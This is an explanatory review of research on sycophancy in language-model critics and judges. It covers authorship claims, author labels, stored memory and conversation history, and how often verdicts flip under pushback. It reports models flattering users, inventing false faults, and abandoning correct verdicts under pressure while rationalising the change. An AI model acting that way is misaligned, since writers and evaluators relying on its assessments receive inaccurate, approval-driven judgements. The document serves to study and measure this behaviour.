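To test whether a critique depends on who seems to be asking, an experimenter can keep the text fixed and vary the claim of authorship. One request includes "I wrote this", another includes "I did not write this", and a third makes no claim. Each request goes to the same model several times, each time in a fresh session so that earlier verdicts can't affect later ones. The difference between two requests' average verdicts measures the effect of the claim, plus some noise.

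Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change verdicts, so adding a sentence might change them too, whatever the sentence claims. Testing two opposite claims helps show whether the claim itself matters. If "I wrote this" and "I did not write this" both raise the score by half a point, authorship probably isn't the reason.

The number of runs determines how small a shift the test can detect. If single scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and each request gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

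$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Yagubyan measured a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. With ten runs per request, the difference between two requests' mean scores has a standard error of 0.27. A shift of 0.3 points is 1.1 standard errors, and noise alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. A shift of 1.0 point is 3.7 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Detecting a true shift of 0.3 points four times out of five would require about 63 runs per request.

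These runs only show how the model treats one text. Spreading the runs over many texts is a better way to find out how it generally responds to a claim of authorship, because the claim may matter more for a mediocre poem than for an obviously wrong proof.

### The original feedback test

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a feedback test that later studies have reused. The test used solutions to mathematics problems, 300 arguments that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to contain logical errors, and 400 poems by four models. Five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, commented on the texts, first after a neutral request and then after requests in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it.

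The assistants wrote comments without scores, so GPT-4 compared the comment on each framed request with the comment on the neutral request and picked the more positive one. Feedback positivity is the share of texts for which GPT-4 picked the comment on the framed request, so a claim with no effect would give about 50%. The sycophancy measure is feedback positivity after favourable claims minus feedback positivity after unfavourable ones, averaged over the three kinds of text.

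The assistants were generally more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. In one example, the user's opinion changed the critique's factual claims as well as its tone. The text argued that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its main premise accurate. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 falsely objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths.

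Feedback positivity measures how often comments become more positive, but not by how much. One extra word of praise each time could raise it to 100% for an assistant whose comments hardly vary between runs, while even a large shift may leave it well below 100% for an assistant whose comments vary a lot.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that the behaviour came from training on human preferences, so they examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

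### Approval or evidence?

Sycophancy is often described as an attempt to win approval, but a model may also treat a user's remark as information about the text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested these explanations on factual questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right.

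The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a textbook than when the user claimed to believe it. An unnamed third party had less influence than the user. Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, though it should have weakened the user's influence if the models were seeking approval. The researchers conclude that the models treat a user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight.

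This explanation less clearly applies to critiques. A user who says "I really like this poem" gives weak evidence that the poem is good, but one who says "I wrote this poem" gives hardly any. The researchers also set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with false claims in each of two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models then gave in to users less often on factual questions, but average feedback positivity barely changed for Llama (49.4% to 49.9%) and rose for Qwen (42.2% to 47.9%).

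That suggests feedback sycophancy may have a different cause, though the evidence is limited. The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 74 mathematics solutions, 28 poems and 22 arguments, so a single argument changes the result for arguments by about 4.5 percentage points.

### The feedback test on a newer model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) reran the original feedback test on GPT-5.4-mini, once without special instructions and once with a system prompt telling the model to be objective, put accuracy before agreement, and judge claims on their merits. GPT-4o compared the comments, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The table shows how often the comment was more positive with the user's claim than without it, excluding ties.

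| User's claim | No special instructions | "Objective" system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Without special instructions, whether the user liked or disliked the text affected the comments far more than whether the user wrote it. If the positivity of comments were normally distributed across runs, 79.5% would correspond to a shift of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. The gap between "I wrote" and "I did not write" was 33.9 percentage points, and the objective prompt cut it to 16.4. The prompt reduced the effect of dislike much less, and dislike still made about 93% of the comments more negative.

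The figure for "I did not write" is close to 50%, so denying authorship changed the comments little. The claim "I wrote" had a large effect, which suggests that GPT-5.4-mini responded to a neutral request more as it would to a request about somebody else's work. If its default had been to treat users as the authors of the texts they submitted, the denial should have had the larger effect.

Naveed and Fain also gave the model two system prompts that told it to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly. Neither increased the effect of "I wrote" much, with positivity at 81.1% and 80.8%. On this task, the model was already about as sycophantic by default as when it was told to be agreeable. However, the experiment covers only one small model.

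### Author names and labels

A claim about authorship can change a verdict even when the user has no stake in the text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write its own version of each of 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one short story in many styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the intended style, under three kinds of labelling.

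| Labels | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. Both favoured whichever version carried the human label. The original labels named Queneau, so his fame could explain some of this, but the models showed a similar bias when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when one version was attributed to "an award-winning AI". The bias also remained at temperature 0.

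This bias is the opposite of the one in *LLM-REVal*, where model reviewers scored machine-written papers above human ones. Those papers had no such labels, so the reviewers could respond only to the text. A judge may therefore prefer a machine's style and still mark down a text labeled as machine-written. Removing the label corrects only the bias it causes, and any preference for machine style remains.

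Institutional names affect reviews of research papers too. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned author identities to manuscripts, then had models act as editors and reviewers. Showing the identities lowered the rate of recommendations to reject by about 25% relative to the average rate. Papers credited to low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field.

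*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) also found that model reviewers favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. The author's gender had smaller effects, but they appeared in several models. The biases were stronger in ratings calculated from token probabilities than in the ratings the models wrote out, so comparing a few written scores may miss them.

Similar effects occur when models judge opinions. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate their agreement with statements that came with different attributions or none. In some cases, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed more when the prompt hid the source. Grok 2 sometimes agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to Grok 2, the reverse of self-preference.

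Most of these effects are not sycophancy, because the user has not indicated a preferred verdict. They become hard to distinguish from sycophancy when the user is also the named author. When a professor pastes in a paper with its title page, the model sees both a prestigious affiliation and a hint about who is asking. Removing the title page measures the combined effect of the two, and attributing the paper to an unrelated professor helps to separate them.

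### Grading in one long conversation

Earlier conversation can also affect a verdict, even if it contains no claim about the author. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, 2026) studied this at City University of Hong Kong with students' reports on software-engineering papers. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports at temperature 0 in three ways: each on its own, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers repeated each procedure three times and averaged the grades.

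Grades from either continuing conversation differed from the independent grades by more than chance would explain. The two orders did not differ clearly from each other in their overall level of grades. But they did produce different rankings of the students, as the intraclass correlations show:

| Procedures compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical order and independent grading | 0.374 |
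| Reverse order and independent grading | 0.511 |
| Alphabetical order and reverse order | 0.532 |

These figures need a noise baseline, because independent grades also vary. When Grok graded the course's full set of 180 reports three times independently, the lowest correlation between two runs was 0.67. An average of three runs should be steadier than a single run. A standard formula from test theory predicts the correlation between two such averages from the correlation $r$ between single runs:

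$$\frac{3r}{1+2r} = \frac{3 \times 0.67}{1 + 2 \times 0.67} \approx 0.86$$

If the earlier messages had no effect, the correlations in the table should be near 0.86, but they are between 0.37 and 0.53. The comparison is approximate, since the 50 reports may be harder to tell apart than the full 180. Some of the drop may also be noise rather than a consistent bias, because one odd grade early in a continuing conversation can influence all the later ones, which can't happen in independent grading. Either way, a student's rank depended on which reports the model had graded before.

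Zhou and colleagues also report that independent grading was best at finding weak work. Of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower, 41.7% were in the bottom fifth of Grok's independent ranking, compared with 33.3% for alphabetical order and 25.0% for reverse order. These percentages are consistent with five, four and three out of 12 low-graded reports, and differences of one or two reports are too small to show that one procedure is more accurate. In the bottom 40% of each ranking, independent grading and reverse order both found six.

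The stronger reason to grade each text in a fresh session is that every writer then faces the same conditions. If the model needs examples of the expected standard, the user can put the same ones at the start of every session.

### Stored memory

The notes that many chat applications store about a user can also influence a reply. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, who averaged 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this material, and measured how often the models avoided saying the user had done anything wrong.

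A memory profile summarising the user increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the user's actual conversations, but also 15% more agreeable when given invented conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the increase may therefore come from having any long conversation in the prompt rather than from information about the user.

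In a separate test, users rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could accurately infer a user's views from earlier conversations. A chatbot might similarly tilt its assessment of a political essay towards the user's views, but neither task involved critiquing a draft, so the size of the effect on critiques is uncertain.

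To find the cause of a memory effect, a researcher can give the model another person's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this with invented users whose profiles match or do not match the question. If a stranger's profile raises the score as much as the user's own, the user's identity does not explain the increase.

Memory can also preserve a claim that the user no longer makes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant stores a claim from one chat and later answers neutral questions. A judge checks whether the assistant treats the claim as a background assumption or states it as fact without attributing it to the user. For a writer, the stored claim might be that an editor loved an early draft.

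The assistant may also accept a false account of its own memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model confirms a memory that does not exist. For example, a writer might say that the assistant found last week's draft almost ready to publish, and the assistant might agree without any record of having said so.

### A kinder tone or a kinder verdict?

The feedback test counts a comment as more positive whether the model has changed its assessment or only its tone. A teacher might phrase the same criticism more gently if the writer is in the room. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that common tests confuse this kind of courtesy with deference. In their example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can acknowledge why the user likes the poem and still say that it has important flaws.

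The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected posts whose top-ranked comment said yes, then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite those comments to engage more openly with the poster's perspective while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as clearly more sycophantic on a combination of four measures, including the positivity measure from the 2023 feedback test.

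People also rated the gentler versions higher. In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting raised the quality ratings of the human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but raised those of comments by models, which were probably gentler to begin with, by only 0.13 points.

The experiment shows that a sycophancy score can rise without a change in the verdict, but the verdict here was only whether the poster was in the wrong. A rewrite can keep that verdict and still make the fault seem smaller, so some changes of tone do change the assessment. In a critique of an essay, for example, "the argument fails" and "the argument could be stronger" both indicate a weakness, but they would lead to different revisions.

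The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.4-mini's 79.5% positivity after "I wrote". Some of it may reflect gentler wording, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their system prompts did not vary agreement and warmth separately. Asking for a score and a list of the main faults along with the critique would separate the two better. If only the wording becomes warmer when the authorship claim changes, and the score and faults stay the same, the claim has affected only the tone.

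The order of points within a critique also matters. *FIGS* (2026), which aims to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, has a rule for replies that open by supporting the user's favoured conclusion and raise reservations only later. A reader who stopped early would miss the reservations and get the wrong impression.

Researchers disagree about what these tests measure, partly because the tests rarely ask people how the replies come across. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed existing methods and found none that explicitly measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. They recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias" when a study has no such evidence. The wording of a test also affects its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and others in which measured sycophancy changed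 substantially when users asked a question instead of making an assertion. Sycophancy figures from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

### Asking for harsh criticism

Users who suspect flattery often ask the model to be brutal, but that framing itself pushes the verdict down. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a strict-marking prompt moved the model's exam marks much further from the human ones.

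In an invented example, a model gives a strong essay 8 and a weak one 6 after a neutral request, but 6 and 4 after a request for brutal criticism. The lower scores add no information about which essay is better or what score either deserves. If the user writes "I wrote this, be brutal", "I wrote this" pushes the score up and "be brutal" pushes it down, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

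A model produces a distribution of verdicts for each request, and no request, even one that draws harsh verdicts, reveals a real opinion that the others distort. A neutral request is useful because it gives every text the same conditions, though the average verdict it produces may still be wrong.

Asking for harsh criticism can also produce false criticism. Someone who asks for ten serious faults will usually get ten, even if the text has fewer. Claude 2's mistaken objection to the argument about sunlight shows that a model can invent a fault when a user seems to want one.

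Asking a model for independent judgement is different from asking it to be severe. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt, which told the model to judge claims on their merits, roughly halved the effect of claiming authorship. To show that a prompt reduces sycophancy, researchers have to find a smaller difference between framings, because lower scores alone could mean that the model is harsher on everyone.

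Instructions against sycophancy can also have side effects. Shapira and colleagues tried two such prompts on the same two small models, and feedback positivity fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. One of the prompts also lowered Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 57.0% to 35.9%. In the larger models, prompts that reduced agreement with users also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A writer could then get a critique that ignores useful information, such as the age of the intended readers.

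A less flattering critic may not improve the writing much either. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two short emails, get feedback from one version of GPT-5.4-mini and revise. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those who used the version without special instructions. Another language model graded the final emails, and the objective group scored only 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The emails were easy to write, so a harder task might have shown a larger difference.

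## Does a verdict that changes under pushback become more accurate?

A model may reverse its verdict when a user disputes it. Suppose a model calls an essay's argument unsound, the writer objects, and the model then calls the argument sound. The change could be noise, if the model would have given the second verdict anyway had the writer simply asked again. It could be a correction, if the objection contained a good argument that the model had missed. Or it could be deference, if the model changed its verdict because somebody disagreed, whatever the merits of the objection.

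The judge's explanation doesn't reveal which of these happened, because a model can produce reasons for either verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, observed that when models accepted a rebuttal, they altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit it and seldom apologised.

Telling the three apart usually takes many texts, a repeat baseline and known correct answers. The baseline shows how much of the change is noise, and the correct answers show whether the rest is mostly improvement. A good argument should move verdicts towards the right answer, while deference moves them towards the objection even when it is wrong.

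Even when the right answer is known, it is hard to tell whether a single reversal was warranted. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. A judge can adopt a wrong answer from a reliable source or accept a baseless claim that happens to be true.

When the strength of the evidence is known, Bayes' rule gives the right amount of change without any answer key. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then reported the answer of an invented second model, along with its supposed accuracy. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

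$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 56\%$$

so it should keep its answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the figure is 43% and the model should switch. The models gave disagreement much more weight than agreement, which Bayes' rule does not justify. *BASIL* (2025) also uses Bayesian updating to measure sycophancy without correct labels. But a writer's objection to a critique comes with no stated accuracy, so correct answers remain the more practical test.

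### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks. The models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether a person or a machine had written a text, and whether replies to political questions were hedges or refusals. Each task had a yes/no version and a five-point version.

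Each judge first gave a baseline verdict, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Trivial changes, such as repeating the request, adding a random string or reversing the order of two arguments, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

Next, the researchers challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. In the scripted challenges, they expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, or claimed that an expert or several reviewers disagreed. In another test, a second model tried to persuade the judge and adapted to the judge's replies. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the baseline.

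| Pressure | Yes/no, first turn | Yes/no, tenth turn | Five-point, first turn | Five-point, tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Persuading model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures for changed verdicts are higher, at 25% to 71% under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against a persuading model. Each range runs from the least to the most affected task, averaged over the nine judges. The scripted range matches the yes/no results for claimed consensus, the most effective scripted challenge. In the persuading-model range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three models succeeded, so the roughly 50% in the table is a better estimate of how often a single model changes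 a verdict.

After ten turns, mild doubt had changed about as many yes/no verdicts as a counterargument had, even though it gave the judge no new information about the text and no argument to accept. Trivial changes had much less effect, so the changed verdicts are hard to explain except as deference.

Five-point verdicts look steadier partly because a score generally had to move at least two points to count as changed, so a drop from 4 to 3 did not count. In *JudgeSense*, where any difference counted, five-point scores were less repeatable than yes/no verdicts. Yes/no verdicts tended to change at the first challenge or not at all, while five-point scores drifted over several turns.

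Under pushback, yes/no verdicts mostly moved towards the stricter label, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while five-point scores on the same items mostly moved towards leniency. The researchers suggest that intermediate scores make it easier to drift towards leniency. The starting verdicts may also matter, because if a judge first called most items safe, most of the changes it can make are to "unsafe".

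These rates probably overstate how often ordinary verdicts would change, because the researchers chose borderline items for most of the tasks. They checked this on 100 randomly chosen items from one safety dataset, using yes/no verdicts. Scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of those verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The persuading models succeeded about 70% of the time on both sets. The researchers did not run this check on the other datasets or on five-point scores. The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would keep their verdicts more often than the models under the same pressure.

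### Repeatable verdicts that change under pressure

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repeatable of the nine judges in *Jagged Judges*, changing 2% of its verdicts after trivial changes. Under sustained pressure it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least repeatable, changing 9% after trivial changes, but it had the lowest rate under sustained pressure.

Repeating a judgment at temperature 0 doesn't show how close a judge is to changing its verdict. Suppose a judge gives "safe" a probability of 60% for one text and 95% for another, and a challenge lowers the log-odds of "safe" by 1 in each case. The probabilities fall to about 36% and 87%, so only the first verdict changes. Judges may also differ in how much the same challenge shifts their log-odds, which repetition can't measure either.

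*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) separated the effect of a challenge from the effect of being asked again. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers at temperature 0. Repeating the request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral invitation to reconsider changed none. But when the follow-up argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. The most effective challenge, a claim that experts disagreed, changed 74%. In *Jagged Judges*, by contrast, claimed expertise changed only about two percentage points more yes/no verdicts than a counterargument did.

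In a second test, the challenge supported an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict already given. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they ended up with the supported answer only 49.4% of the time, slightly less than the 51.3% after a neutral follow-up. Verdicts must therefore have moved away from the supported answer about as often as towards it. Since some verdicts changed after a challenge that supported them, the judges seem to have treated a challenge as a sign of error without properly weighing its content.

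The two tests are hard to reconcile. Challenges against a verdict succeeded 49% of the time in the first test but only about 18% of the time in the second, assuming that about half of the changes in the second test went towards the supported answer. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though both rates are far above the neutral baseline.

The judges' stated confidence gave little indication that a verdict would later change. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence was at least 70 for every verdict, including those that changed.

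When a verdict changed, the new explanation overlapped little with the old one, averaging 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir see this as a sign that the judges rationalised the change afterwards. However, a judge that had found a real mistake would also need new reasons, so low overlap doesn't show whether the judge was deferring or correcting an error.

A changed verdict may also change back. Of 59 verdicts challenged three times in different ways, 10.2% differed from the baseline after the first challenge, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third. The final verdict can therefore depend on when the user stops arguing.

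### Do the changes correct mistakes?

Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* include correct labels. Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of verdict changes moved away from the correct label, and under pressure from a persuading model, 70% did. *Jagged Judges* divides the results into 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure. In only three did a statistically significant majority of changes move towards the correct label. Pressure didn't necessarily make verdicts less accurate in the other 57, because some may have had no clear majority either way.

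Whether pushback improves accuracy depends partly on how many verdicts were right to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of initial verdicts that are right, $c$ the share of right verdicts that become wrong, and $w$ the share of wrong verdicts that become right. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,w - a\,c$$

and the share of changes that do harm is

$$\frac{a\,c}{a\,c + (1-a)\,w}$$

In the first test by Dutta and Moharir, 68% of the initial verdicts matched human preferences. Challenges reversed 45% of these right verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones. By the formula, 64% of the reversals (0.306/0.479) were harmful, changing a right verdict to a wrong one, which matches the figure they report. Wrong verdicts were somewhat more likely to change, but right ones were about twice as common, so accuracy would fall from 68% to about 55%.

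A judge that changed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate would have a harmful share equal to its initial accuracy, $a$. The meaning of a 60% harmful share in *Jagged Judges* therefore depends on how often the judges were initially right on the borderline items. If they were right on 60% of them, they showed no ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. If they were right on 75%, wrong verdicts changed at twice the rate of right ones, which would show some ability. In both cases, more verdicts got worse than better.

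Some labels may also be wrong, since people disagree about borderline items too. Random label errors would pull the harmful share towards 50%, so the true share may be higher than the published one.

A judge may change a correct verdict because it finds a false argument plausible, as a person might, rather than out of deference. Kim and Khashabi make a cleaner comparison by varying how an objection was presented while keeping its content the same. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a conflicting answer from another model. By design, about half of the original answers were wrong, and in those cases the conflicting answer was right.

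When the challenge gave only the other answer, the models accepted it 24% of the time if the wording was formal and 84.5% of the time if a user flatly asserted it. Neither version gave reasons, so the difference can't come from better evidence. The formal version also told the models to consider their earlier analysis, which may have helped them keep their answers.

Challenging all of a judge's verdicts leaves its accuracy unchanged when its initial accuracy is $w/(w+c)$. If its initial accuracy is higher, the challenges make it less accurate.

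| Challenge | Right verdicts that changed | Wrong verdicts that changed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and Moharir, all challenges to the verdict | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Kim and Khashabi, flat assertion | 76% | 93% | 55% |
| Kim and Khashabi, full argument as a follow-up | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Kim and Khashabi, both arguments side by side | 31% | 56% | 64% |

Challenges improved the accuracy of Kim and Khashabi's models because it started at about 50%. If a model started at 80% and the same rates applied, challenging every answer with a full argument would lower its accuracy to about 57%. Models can drop wrong answers more readily than right ones and still lose accuracy if most of their answers were right at the start, so the experiment doesn't conflict with *Jagged Judges*.

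The formula counts a wrong verdict as improved only if it becomes right, which matters when there are more than two options. Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly challenged three small models in *TRUTH DECAY*. On one set of questions with ten options each, Claude Haiku changed its wrong answers up to 50% of the time and its right ones only about 10% of the time, yet its accuracy fell. A model that drops a wrong answer can easily choose another wrong one, but it always loses accuracy when it drops a right one. The same problem can affect marks out of ten, since a judge that gave a 4 to an essay worth 6 may raise the mark to 9 after an objection.

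Experiments usually challenge every verdict, but writers are more likely to contest a low mark than a high one. Suppose an essay deserves a 7 and a judge gives it a 6, 7 or 8 equally often, so the average is correct. If the writer contests every 6 and 7, and each contested mark rises by one point, the average becomes 7.67. The 6s are corrected, but the 7s become 8s, so random error turns into a bias in the writer's favour.

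### Which verdicts are likely to change?

In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of whether verdicts on an item would change under pressure was how strongly the nine models agreed beforehand. *Jagged Judges* measured agreement by counting how many models gave the most common baseline verdict on each item. Items with less agreement tended to have more verdict changes in all 84 combinations of task and pressure. The average rank correlation had a strength of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

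A judge's own consistency was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.42 for repeating the same request and 0.37 for reversing the order of the arguments. Most verdicts never changed on repetition, so repeating the request could not separate moderately secure verdicts from very secure ones.

Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern with only two judges. Challenges changed 43% of verdicts on pairs where the judges initially agreed and 75% where they disagreed. The 75% figure is based on only 17 pairs.

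The judges also changed their verdicts more often on items that had divided human annotators. In one safety dataset, some labels were unanimous and others came from a two-to-one vote. When the pushback claimed a consensus, the judges changed 26.6% of their yes/no verdicts on the unanimous items and 37.0% on the split ones. So some of the changes reflect unclear cases, but many verdicts changed even when all the annotators had agreed.

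Judges changed their verdicts most often when deciding whether a text was machine-written, perhaps because they had to infer the answer from style. Averaged over the six kinds of pressure, GPT-5 kept only about 3% of its five-point verdicts on this task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 72%. A student accused of using AI could therefore change some judges' verdicts simply by objecting, whether or not the accusation is true.

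Agreement among models predicts that a verdict will hold, not that it is right, because models can share a mistake.

### Keeping the good corrections

In *Jagged Judges*, 37% to 44% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were improvements. A judge that never changed its verdict would avoid deference, but it would also reject valid objections. A judge should reconsider when a writer points out that it misread a sentence or overlooked a source.

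Newer models still have trouble telling correct pushback from incorrect pushback. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer to match a claim from the user or from a source described as reliable. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
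| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better on a test of sycophancy alone. But if half of the reliable source's claims were correct and Opus 5 adopted only 27% of the total, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. By the same reasoning, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the incorrect ones. Accepting a claim from a reliable source can be reasonable even when the claim is false, so Sonnet 5's errors here are not all due to deference. Its adoption of 78% of users' unsupported claims is harder to defend.

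Presenting a disagreement side by side, instead of as a rebuttal, may preserve more of the good corrections. Kim and Khashabi gave models the same two arguments either as an original answer followed by a user's rebuttal or side by side in a single request. The models chose the challenging answer 56.1% of the time as a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time side by side. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones in both formats, and the gap was slightly larger side by side, at 24.6 percentage points instead of 21.1. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and chose the challenging answer more often side by side.

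Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest asking the model to evaluate both positions in a new session. For an essay, the user could paste in the disputed criticism and the reply to it without saying who wrote either. A second run with the two in reverse order would check for position bias. Kim and Khashabi's evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the benefit for essays is untested.

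## How well do model verdicts on essays, papers and opinions match human judgement?

A model judge can return the same verdict in every run, keep it under pushback and still disagree with a competent human reader. Researchers usually check this by comparing model scores with human ones. The two sets of scores can match in three ways: they can have the same average, rank the texts the same way, or be close on each text. In this invented example, a person and three model judges score three essays on a ten-point scale.

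| | Person | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Essay 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Essay 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average score | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average error | | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

Judge A ranks the essays in reverse order, although its average score is right. Judge B scores every essay three points too low but ranks them correctly. Judge C has the smallest average error, but it gives every essay a 6, so its scores don't show which is best. A small error may therefore mean only that a judge's scores stay close to the middle of the scale.

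### Ten sets of instructions for 7,083 papers

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, measured all three kinds of match on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, each with three to five human reviews. They compared the average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, with DeepSeek-V3.2's rating under each of ten sets of instructions. The table shows five of these sets. An area chair is the senior academic who turns a paper's reviews into a recommendation.

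| Instructions | Average difference from human rating | Average error per paper | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Standard review, different layout | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Critical tone | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer guidelines and area-chair advice to be selective | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus past score patterns and an order to lower ratings | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

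The instructions changed the average rating by up to 1.4 points but had little effect on the order of the papers. The version with the closest average had the worst rank correlation of the ten. It told the model to settle on a rating and then usually subtract about a point, so the close average mainly shows that the model followed this instruction.

Even the smallest error in the table, 0.94 points, is probably only slightly better than a judge like Judge C would achieve by giving every paper the same typical rating. Qin and colleagues also trained a small language model, SciBERT, to predict the human ratings from the papers' text. On papers outside its training set, it explained 37% of the variance and missed by 0.79 points on average. If its errors were roughly normally distributed, the average human ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, and giving every paper the same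 typical rating would miss by about 1.0 point.

SciBERT also ranked the papers better than DeepSeek did, with a correlation of 0.61. It had an advantage because it learned from human ratings of other papers at the same conference. Some of what it learned may have been reviewers' tastes, such as a preference for certain topics, rather than signs of good research. But its result shows that the text contains information about human ratings that DeepSeek's verdicts did not reflect.

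Human ratings are noisy too, which limits how well any judge can match them. Stable differences between papers accounted for 60% to 73% of the variance in the average human rating, depending on the field. A judge that knew what rating each paper would get from an unlimited number of reviewers would have a correlation of 0.78 to 0.85 with the actual averages, the square root of those shares. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains only part of DeepSeek's low correlation.

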